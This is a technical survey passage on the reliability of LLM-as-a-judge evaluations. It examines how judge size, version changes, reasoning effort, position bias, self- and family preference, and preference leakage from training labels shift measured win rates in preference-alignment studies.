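*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares two ways of upgrading a judge. The first is to use larger Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the second is to move through four successive MiniMax releases, M2 to M2.7. Three of the four datasets contain pairs of answers with a known human preference or correct choice: 419 pairs from LLMBar (designed to mislead judges), 894 from PandaLM and 1,997 from Chatbot Arena. The fourth, Judge's Verdict, has 200 single answers to technical questions, which the judge scores on a three-level scale. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges.

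| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares two judges on the same items, to find out which increases in size or version made a real difference. Suppose the larger judge corrects 30 of the smaller one's mistakes but makes 15 new ones. The test ignores every item that both judges get right or both get wrong, which leaves these 45. If the judges were equally accurate, each of the 45 items would be equally likely to favour either judge. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would happen about 4% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for a significant result.

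However, Yang and colleagues ran 18 of these tests. If no upgrade made any difference and the tests were independent, there would still be a 60% chance of at least one probability below 5%. They therefore applied Holm's correction. It starts with the smallest probability, which must be below 5% divided by 18, or 0.28%. The next smallest must be below 5% divided by 17, and so on until one fails. The 4% in the example would not pass.

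Only two results passed the corrected significance threshold, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. That step raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and gave a smaller gain on Chatbot Arena. None of the nine MiniMax tests reached even the uncorrected threshold, and no release differed from the previous one by more than 2.2 points. The later upgrades may still have had an effect, because the tests compared only neighbouring models and could miss a gain spread over several steps, such as the further six points on LLMBar between the 4B and 32B judges. But on the Arena votes, which are closest to the data used in preference alignment, the 32B judge scored only six points higher than the 1.7B judge, despite being nearly 19 times larger.

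The benefit of a newer version also depends on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges with their built-in reasoning turned off. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, kappa for the same three judges was 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. The newer judges were much better at finding the correct answer but agreed with people's preferences hardly any more than the older one did. This fits the earlier finding that larger Claude judges agreed less with Arena voters than a smaller one did.

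### How judge size changes wins, ties and losses

Yang and colleagues also measured how often each judge changed its verdict on LLMBar when the two answers swapped places. Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs, and the MiniMax releases on 11.7% to 14.7%. These judges come from different families, so the drop can't be attributed to size alone. Across all eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often (a correlation of −0.957). Part of this correlation follows arithmetically, because a judge that chooses by position is right only about half the time.

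Under the conservative scoring rule, a prompt counts as a tie if the judge's choice of winner flips when the order of the responses is swapped. A judge that flips less records more wins and more losses. Suppose one judge flips on 32% of prompts and another on 12%, and both decide the rest by content, favouring the tested method on 55% of them. The first judge records wins on about 37% of all prompts and losses on 31%, while the second records wins on about 48% and losses on 40%. Position can cause most of a judge's ties. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that in one set of tests, 232 of a Gemma judge's 240 evenly split results came from the judge sticking to one position.

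| | Judge with 32% flips | Judge with 12% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 37.4% | 48.4% |
| Ties | 32.0% | 12.0% |
| Losses | 30.6% | 39.6% |
| Half-tie win rate | 53.4% | 54.4% |
| Decisive win rate | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Net margin | +6.8 points | +8.8 points |

On the same answers, the steadier judge raises the raw win rate by 11 points and the loss rate by nine, so the lead grows by only two points. A reader who saw only the win rate might think the method had improved. In practice, the decisive win rate would probably move towards 50%, because many of the extra verdicts would come from close pairs.

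Larger models tend to have less position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers general tasks as well as judging, found more severe bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. But there are clear exceptions. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from 50%. In the Claude family, the gap shrank with size, from 4.1 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 to 1.5 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's larger model had a bigger gap than its smaller one, with 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.3 for GPT-5.4-mini. Google's newer model had a bigger gap than its older one, with 3.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

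A judge can also have little overall position bias and still flip often, changing its choice when the order changes. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had two sizes of Qwen3-VL choose the best of several images, shown in three different orders. The 4B judge chose the first image 48% of the time. The 8B judge chose it 27.3% of the time, close to the 27.8% expected by chance, yet its choice changed with the order on 43% of prompts. The researchers had compressed the 8B model's weights to fit it in memory, so they also tested the 4B model with the same compression, which made almost no difference. The flip rate is therefore more useful for predicting ties than the average preference for one position.

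The flip rate depends on the answers as well as the judge. In Norman and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini flipped on 12.7% of MT-Bench items and 38.0% of the harder JudgeBench items, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The same judge upgrade could therefore remove many ties from one study and few from another.

A larger judge may record more ties if it withholds verdicts more often. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave two judges from one family the same evidence on 300 claims. The 9B judge got 186 right and the larger one only 156. The larger judge reached a verdict on only about 146 claims, compared with 203 for the 9B judge, though its verdicts were right slightly more often (81% compared with 75%). In comparisons that allow ties, the same tendency would lower both the win rate and the loss rate.

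### Three version changes with frozen weights

A new version of a judge often differs from the old one in size as well as training. Zhang and Yang limited this problem by choosing three pairs of open-weight judges that were similar in size and fixing the exact weights of each judge. Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 both have 27 billion parameters, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2 both have 24 billion. Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion between versions 3 and 4. Each judge scored at least 220 research proposals adapted from machine-learning conference submissions, using the same prompt and sampling settings.

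The shifts in the table are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. The rerun column gives Kendall's tau between two runs of the same version, first for the old judge and then for the new one. Turnover is the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed.

| Version change | Average shift | Tau, old against new | Tau on a rerun | Turnover in top 30% | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 37% | 18% |
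| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.76 | 59% | 86% |

In all three families, the old and new versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself. The difference is small for Qwen, where much of the apparent reordering is noise that a rerun would also have produced. Gemma's average shift is small enough to be chance, but it combines large changes in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they rated highest. It also matched the reviewers' soundness ratings better than any of the other five judges did (correlation 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35), so a new judge may change the order because it is a better judge.

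Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. The chance that two randomly chosen proposals both get that score is 0.93 × 0.93, or 86%, which accounts for the tied pairs. The 59% turnover means little because most of the new top 30% had to come from proposals with equal scores.

Mistral 3.2 wrote a different, specific assessment of each proposal, then gave nearly all of them the same score. Its output was always readable, and reading its comments would not have revealed the problem. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than Mistral 3.1 did, so the fault lay in turning an assessment into a score.

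To find the cause, they then varied the settings on 48 of the proposals. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, made little difference. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning cut the share of proposals that got Mistral 3.2's most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, but hardly affected Mistral 3.1. On 48 pieces of code, Mistral 3.2 gave its most common score only 31% of the time. The failure therefore came from a combination of version, prompt and task.

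The direction of a shift is also hard to predict. In further tests through commercial services, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's Pro model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its cheaper Flash model.

These are scores of single research proposals, not win rates between alignment methods, so the numbers don't transfer directly. A uniform shift in strictness would not affect side-by-side verdicts. A tau of 0.61 between proposals also doesn't imply the same tau between methods, because many individual reversals would cancel out in a win rate. The loss of resolution is most directly relevant to studies that score each answer separately and count the higher score as a win. If a new judge behaved like Mistral 3.2, nearly nine in ten of those comparisons would be ties. Gemma's result applies less directly, but it shows that an average can hide differences in how a judge treats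 weak and strong answers. If one method mostly repairs bad answers and another mostly improves good ones, a change in that treatment could favour one of them.

### Strictness in twelve essay judges

In a larger study of differences in strictness, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges each score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times, from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge's average was 219 points above the strictest judge's. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because correlation doesn't depend on how high or low a judge's scores are overall.

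All five version changes in the study shifted the average score by more than chance would explain.

| Version change | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. Sunkavalli reached all the judges through one hosted service, so changes to the software that runs the models could have contributed to these shifts, along with the new weights.

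In the same study, differences in judges' overall strictness accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores, and their differing reactions to individual essays accounted for another 14.3%. Differences between a judge's repeated scores of the same essay accounted for 7.8%. Reactions to individual essays would affect paired comparisons, unlike overall strictness, and could change how methods rank if a judge consistently favoured one method's style.

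### Reasoning effort and prompts

Larger and newer judges often reason for longer before giving a verdict, so the effect of reasoning can be mistaken for an effect of size. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by testing three sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning turned on and off. The table shows accuracy on three parts of RewardBench, with reasoning off and then on.

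| Judge | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.5% / 46.6% | 47.8% / 48.1% | 51.5% / 70.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% / 60.1% | 71.6% / 71.7% | 65.8% / 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1% / 78.8% | 84.2% / 87.7% | 77.1% / 96.1% |

On difficult chat, turning reasoning on helped the 1.7B judge as much as replacing it with a 4B judge that did not reason. On safety, using the larger model helped a lot, while reasoning hardly helped. When a study replaces a small judge with a large reasoning judge, readers can't tell whether size or reasoning produced the gain. The sampling settings also differed slightly between reasoning and non-reasoning modes, but probably not enough to explain gaps of this size.

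Reasoning also affects ties. With reasoning on, the 4B judge gave the same verdict in both orders 91.3% of the time, up from 83.4%. This cut its flip rate by almost half with no change in size or version, so it would also record fewer ties under the conservative rule.

More reasoning does not always make a judge more reliable. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) measured how much judges favour a score because of where it appears in the list of options. On one dataset, GPT-OSS-20B's bias measure fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges generally became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first, but a few of the best models stayed stable or improved slightly on difficult items.

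*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) varied reasoning effort and model tier in separate runs, but it may not have fully separated their effects. In the runs with more expensive models, it left reasoning at each provider's default, which may not mean the same amount of reasoning for a cheap model and an expensive one.

Changing a judge's prompt can affect results more than changing its version. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared the two on about 1,500 AI assistant answers, scored from 0 to 1 on five qualities. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average score by at most 0.07 on any quality. Keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro but telling it to mark more strictly lowered the average score by up to 0.15. In Yorke's experiment, a shorter prompt more than doubled the share of ties when the judge and answers stayed the same.

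### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

When a score falls over time, the system may have got worse or the judge may have changed. If both versions of the judge are available, the simplest check is to have them score the same texts. Sunkavalli calculated that 20 essays would be enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points in Opus, would take about 100 essays. But the old version may become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did partway through Sunkavalli's study, or a provider may change a model without announcing it.

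Li's method is for this second case. It uses a fixed set of answers, called anchors, that people have already scored, and has the current judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

The method decides when the gap has changed enough by making what amounts to a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets repeatedly that the gap has moved from its original level. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Five qualities and two possible directions require ten such series, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often someone checks. The common alternative is to run an ordinary significance test on recent scores after each new observation.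 In Li's simulations, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

A second set of bets tests for a fall in the system's own scores and raises a system alarm if it detects one. If only this alarm goes off, the method attributes the change to the system. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of answers after the system alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge makes the system's scores unreliable.

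Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, rescoring one of 200 anchors after every five answers. The method detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, but avoiding that error was easy here because a more lenient judge raises scores and the second alarm responds only to a fall. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it made the system look worse. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries.

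The method can fail when there are too few anchors. In a test with an artificial drop in the judge's scores, Li used 50 anchors, rescored one after every 20 answers and shortened the waiting period to 50. The system alarm usually went off long before the anchor alarm, and the method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs. The method also can't show whether the system got worse at the same time as the judge changed, because it then attributes the drop only to the judge.

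## Experiments that cross judge families with model families

When a Qwen judge ranks a Qwen model first, it may be favouring its own family, or the Qwen model may have written the best answers. Judges from other families can help tell these apart. The Qwen judge shows extra support for its family only if it rates the same Qwen answers higher than the other judges do. Han and Kim made this kind of comparison against human voters in their provider table. A crossed design makes it among judges, by having every judge family compare every pair of model families.

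### Comparing along a row and down a column

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran a crossed experiment with four open-weight model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each of the four judges compared answers to 194 prompts across all six pairings of the families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 × 6 × 2 × 4). No judge evaluated its own answers, so the study measures a preference for answers from other models in the judge's family. The researchers averaged the verdicts from the two orders, so contradictory verdicts gave each answer half a win.

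Let P(*j*, *c*) be the half-tie win rate that judge family *j* gives model family *c* against the other three families. It has two parts besides the baseline of one half:

P(*j*, *c*) = 1/2 + *b*_c + γ_jc

The term *b*_c is the candidate's strength, which is how far its average over all four judges lies above or below 50%. The term γ_jc is the judge-method interaction, called *d* in the earlier model and applied here to families. The strengths add up to zero, as do the interactions along each row (one judge, all candidates) and down each column (one candidate, all judges). The full formula also has a term for a judge's general generosity, but it drops out because every comparison divides exactly one point between two answers.

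An obvious way to measure bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family *f* with its average support for the other three, which means reading along the judge's row:

row comparison = 4/3 × (*b*_f + γ_ff)

Since the strengths add up to zero, the other three families have an average strength of −*b*_f/3, and the subtraction leaves four thirds of *b*_f in the result. A strong family therefore makes its judge look biased. The alternative is to keep the candidate fixed and compare its own family's judge with the other three judges, which means reading down the candidate's column:

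column comparison = 4/3 × γ_ff

Here *b*_f appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. The table gives both comparisons in percentage points.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Own judge's average support for other families | Row comparison | Column comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 46.0 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 48.6 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
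| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 48.6 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 50.1 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 points more than the other judges gave it (the column comparison). Comparing each judge's score for its own family with its scores for the other families (the row comparison) makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge neutral. This is misleading because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, which raises Qwen's row figure by 8.4 points and lowers Yi's by 8.0. Across the four families, the candidates' strength correlates at 0.95 with the row figures and at −0.24 with the column figures.

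All four column figures are positive and statistically significant, and their average of 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4) is large enough to change some rankings. The outside judges gave Llama's answers 50.9 and Gemma's 45.9, but the Gemma judge gave Gemma's answers 54.3. If the Gemma judge gave Llama's answers the same score as the average outside judge, it would put Gemma ahead by about three points, while the Llama judge would probably put Llama ahead by about eight.

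However, like any judge swap, the column comparison can't detect a preference that all the judges share. And if three other judges rated a family too low, that family's own judge would appear biased even if it rated the family fairly.

### How large the effect is

Position bias probably hides some of the family preference. When the order of the two answers was swapped, the judges picked a different winner for 55.4% of pairs, ranging from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma. Random errors alone can't make a judge change its verdict on more than half of its pairs, so position must have affected Gemma's choices. A judge that picked the first answer 88% of the time, regardless of content, would be expected to have the same rate as Gemma.

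When a judge contradicts itself on a pair, the pair counts as a tie and adds nothing to the measured preference. The average lift was 6.7 points across all pairs and 21.1 points across those with consistent verdicts. If the judges had all contradicted themselves equally often, removing these ties would have raised the figure only to about 15 (6.7/0.446). The rest of the increase comes from a different mix of judges and pairs, since Qwen gave many more consistent verdicts than Gemma. Awuni and colleagues therefore don't treat 21.1 as a corrected estimate.

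Ties also explain why the study has four families instead of five. Falcon 40B declared a tie in 88.5% of its judgments, compared with an average of 3.4% for the others, and its own answers almost never won. The researchers excluded it under criteria they had set before calculating any family preference. A judge that ties nearly everything gives every model about half a win per comparison, so Falcon would have appeared to have almost no family preference even if it had a strong one.

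The average lift stayed positive in 72 versions of the analysis with different prompts, judge sizes and treatments of ties, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. It was 4.6 points with the smaller judges from each family. Removing the Qwen judge cut it to 3.7 points.

Awuni and colleagues compared the 6.7-point lift with the gaps between neighbouring models in an AlpacaEval top ten to give a sense of its scale. The median gap was 1.09 points, and the lift exceeded eight of the nine gaps. The figures measure different things, since the lift is between judges and the gaps are between models under one judge. Family preference would also matter only where neighbouring models belong to different families.

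This second point limits how far the finding applies to preference alignment, where researchers usually apply several methods to one base model. If that model is a Qwen model, a Qwen judge may favour all the trained versions about equally. This bias largely cancels when the reference is the SFT model, because that model comes from the same base. The bias can change the ranking of the methods only if training has brought some versions closer than others to the kind of output the judge favours.

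### Familiar text

A judge may favour models from its own family because their text is familiar to it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that models overrate text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict, whether or not they wrote it.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether this extends to families by measuring the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, making its own family's text about twice as predictable to the judge. They then fitted a regression for the odds that a judge supports an answer. With controls for strength, style and length, belonging to the judge's family raised the odds by 35% (a coefficient of 0.299). Controlling for predictability as well cut the increase to 12% (0.116), a 61% fall in the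 coefficient.

This doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. A clear, conventional answer may be both easier to predict and better, and adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. If familiarity matters, it could create differences in win rate between methods applied to the same base model, because some methods change the model's style more than others.

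### Judges that rank their own answers

Most research on the subject concerns a narrower case, in which the judge compares its own answers with other models' answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defined self-preference as a model scoring its own text higher than other text that people consider equally good. It found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

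In September 2026, Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. The baseline is human preference instead of outside judges, so a strong model's deserved wins do not count as bias. The 70% is a relative increase, so a response that people prefer 30% of the time would win 51% of the time when its own model judges, and one they prefer half the time would win 85% of the time.

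A medical study from the same month shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. The main measure is the average rank an answer gets from the seven other judges minus the rank its own model gives it. This again compares results down a column, but uses ranks instead of win rates.

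The table covers five of the eight judges. Its two columns of ranks follow from the study's average ranks and win rates.

| Model | Rank from other judges | Rank from itself | Places gained | Share of rivals it ranks below itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
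| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The last column alone would suggest that Opus is the most biased judge and that the Qwen models are biased against their own answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus near the top and the Qwen models near the bottom. Opus's smaller gain doesn't show that it is less biased than the two GPT models, because the other judges already placed it second on average, which left it little room to gain more.

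Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. Its scores were probably lower because it marks strictly in general. Scores alone would have suggested that Terra underrates its own answers.

Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias, which averaged 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown on 200 questions. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference, leaving a bias of 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. The bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the same models judged simulated consultations with patients, which suggests that the bias depends on the task. A forum post by Garg (2026), *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, also suggests this, as it found that judges only slightly favoured stories from their own family.

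Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. This figure includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it can't show how much judges favour related models. *Play Favorites (2025)* tested for both self-preference and family bias, using expert human ratings as the outside standard. It analysed nine models' answers to almost 600 prompts with a regression that allows for differences in how judges use the scale. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models.

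### Whether the preference is deserved

Having several judges rate the same answer can show that one rates it higher than the others do, but not which of them is right. A Qwen judge might rate Qwen's answers higher because they have a real merit that the other judges don't detect. The medical study can't show which of its judges were right because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers.

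In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with known answers to measure how often self-preference is justified. Eleven judges compared their own solutions with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. On mathematics problems where exactly one solution was right, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own, and Llama-3.3-70B 95.2%. On the other two tasks, both models were right between 81% and 89% of the time in such cases. Better problem-solvers preferred their own answers more often, largely because those answers were more often right.

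However, in the same experiment, when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it still chose its own solution 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. The two findings are compatible because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own solutions with an opponent's on 100 problems where exactly one of the two is right, and its own is right on 96. If it votes for itself on all 96 and on three of the other four, 97% of its votes for itself are correct, even though it misses most of its own mistakes.

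The high figure is therefore less reassuring when the opponents are weak, and in this study they included models with only one or two billion parameters. Against an equally good opponent, a judge that always picked its own correct solutions and picked 86% of its wrong ones would be right in only 54% of its votes for itself. Preference-alignment studies usually compare models of similar strength, so they are closer to this case than to the experiment. Chen and colleagues did find that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

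Some apparent self-preference may be ordinary error. A judge that can't solve a problem will often pick the wrong solution whoever wrote it, and sometimes that solution will be its own. Puig-Hall and Oozeer (2026) measured how often judges made such mistakes when neither answer was theirs, and used that rate as the baseline. Only 51% of the initially significant self-preference findings remained significant against it.

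*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) describes a setting where the bias hardly appears. Four mid-tier models received instructions that a program can check, such as writing everything in capitals. When a draft broke an instruction, the researchers found an edit that the program confirmed as a fix, then asked either the draft's author or a model from another family to accept or reject it. Across 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) is no evidence that authors defend their own work.

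The comparison models varied in strictness, though, with rejection rates from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they reviewed, and a strict reviewer can hide an author model's reluctance to accept corrections. Guey and Bougault also say that their sample is too small to rule out effects below about 13 points. Accepting a correction with a clear purpose is also a different task from choosing the better of two complete answers, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended win rates.

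Awuni and colleagues collected human labels on open-ended prompts to test whether judges' extra support for their own family's answers was deserved. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and on the 248 of these that could be matched, adding the human verdict to the regression left the same-family coefficient almost unchanged (0.370 before and 0.382 after). This is weak evidence that the extra support was undeserved, because the coefficient could hardly have fallen either way. Every judge saw every pair, so each pair has one judge related to the better answer and another related to the worse one, which makes the human verdict uncorrelated with family membership by design. The controls for model strength have the same weakness. A more direct test would measure whether a Gemma judge agrees with people less often than outside judges do when one of the answers is Gemma's.

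### When the judge also supplied the training signal

A judge can be connected to an alignment method through the training data, even if it comes from a different family than the base model. Many preference datasets contain labels from a language model, and the same model or one from the same family often judges the results. A model trained on those labels learns that judge's preferences, including any that people don't share. In AlpacaFarm, for example, training a PPO model on simulated preferences improved its results with the simulated judges but not with people.

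In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, called students, on each teacher's answers. Students with the same base model differ only in which teacher's answers they were trained on. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. On AlpacaEval, the ranking of two Mistral students reversed when the judge changed.

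| Judge | Student of GPT-4o wins | Student of Gemini wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The researchers summarise such results in a leakage score. GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95% across the two judges, and its win rate is 9.15 points higher when its own teacher is the judge, or 19.9% of that average. Gemini's student averages 54.05% and also scores 9.15 points higher with its teacher as judge, or 16.9% of its average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. When both averages are near 50%, the score roughly equals the number of points by which a student's win rate changes between the judges.

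The score depends heavily on how the student learned from the teacher. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, it averaged 23.6% across AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard when students imitated the teacher's answers through SFT. The researchers also tested DPO, which is closer to most preference-alignment studies. They first trained a model on human-written answers, then had each teacher choose the better of two answers to every prompt and trained the model on those choices. The average fell to 5.2%, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval, though the AlpacaEval score may be little more than noise. Showing the model a few of the teacher's answers in its prompt, with no training, gave −2.7%.

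Because of these differences, overlap can reverse the order of two methods with close scores. If one method imitates the judge's answers and another learns only from its choices, the judge will probably inflate the first method's score more. Overlap should not inflate the score of a method trained on human labels. Even when all the methods use the same labels, one that optimises harder for them may learn more of the judge's preferences, though Li and colleagues did not test this. Mixing the teacher's answers with text from other sources lowered the score roughly in proportion to the share of other text, with no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

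The influence can also pass through an intermediate model. When a Mistral model trained on a teacher's answers generated the training data for a new Mistral model, the original teacher, as judge, still favoured the new model, with a leakage score of 19.3% to 22.3%. Researchers who use someone else's reward model or a public dataset may therefore introduce an overlap with the judge without knowing it.

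A second judge from the same family is a poor check because it may share the first judge's preference. Li and colleagues kept the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash but replaced the judges with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The leakage score was still 8.9%, a little over a third of its original value. It was 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, but these were also weaker judges, and the random errors of a weaker judge shrink any measured preference.

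Suppose method A uses labels from GPT-4o, method B uses human labels, and A truly loses to B by one point of net margin. If two judges are equally biased, a leakage score of 5.2% means each adds about five points of margin to its own student. The table's figures depend on the assumption that a model related to the judge keeps the same share of the preference with DPO as with SFT.

| Judge | Extra margin for A | Recorded margin of A over B |
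|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 points | +4 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 points | +1 point |
| Unrelated judge | 0 points | −1 point |

The two related judges both wrongly rate A as better, and their agreement makes the result look robust. The smaller margin under GPT-4 Turbo could easily be mistaken for sampling error.

Inspecting a judge's behaviour is unlikely to reveal its bias toward its own student. When asked which of two answers came from its own student, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, and the other two judges did worse than chance. A small classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers do carry traces of their origin. Style explains part of the bias. In a later run with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, rewriting the answers to remove their stylistic features lowered the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test on human-labelled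 comparisons, telling the judge to be impartial did not reduce its bias, but a correction estimated from similar labelled examples cut it by more than half.

Choosing a judge from another developer does not guarantee independence. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 rated each other's students almost exactly alike, with leakage scores of −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. When either judge was paired with Gemini, the scores were 16% or more. A researcher checking GPT-4o's verdicts would therefore have seen a large change with Gemini but almost none with LLaMA. Human labels on 100 questions suggested that Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA.

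## Judge checks reported in published papers

A paper about a new training method can check its judge on a small scale by repeating the main comparison with a second judge and reporting the results in an appendix. How much this check shows depends on the size of the gaps between methods and on what else changed along with the judge.

### Two Qwen judges and three training methods

Huang and Galatolo's appendix gives enough detail to work through in full. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in three ways, each starting from the same SFT model. Ordinary DPO calculates directly how each parameter should change. MeZO saves memory by nudging all the parameters in random directions and measuring the effect on the training error. CA-ZODPO also uses trial nudges, but mostly restricts them to directions in which the model's internal activity differs between the preferred and rejected answers. The table shows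 how the 7B and 32B Qwen judges rated each trained model against the SFT model, using the same 500 prompts and instructions.

| Method | Judge | Wins/ties/losses | Raw win rate | Half-tie win rate | Decisive win rate | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-ZODPO | 7B | 34.2/39.4/26.4 | 34.2% | 53.9% | 56.4% | +7.8 |
| CA-ZODPO | 32B | 34.6/36.8/28.6 | 34.6% | 53.0% | 54.7% | +6.0 |
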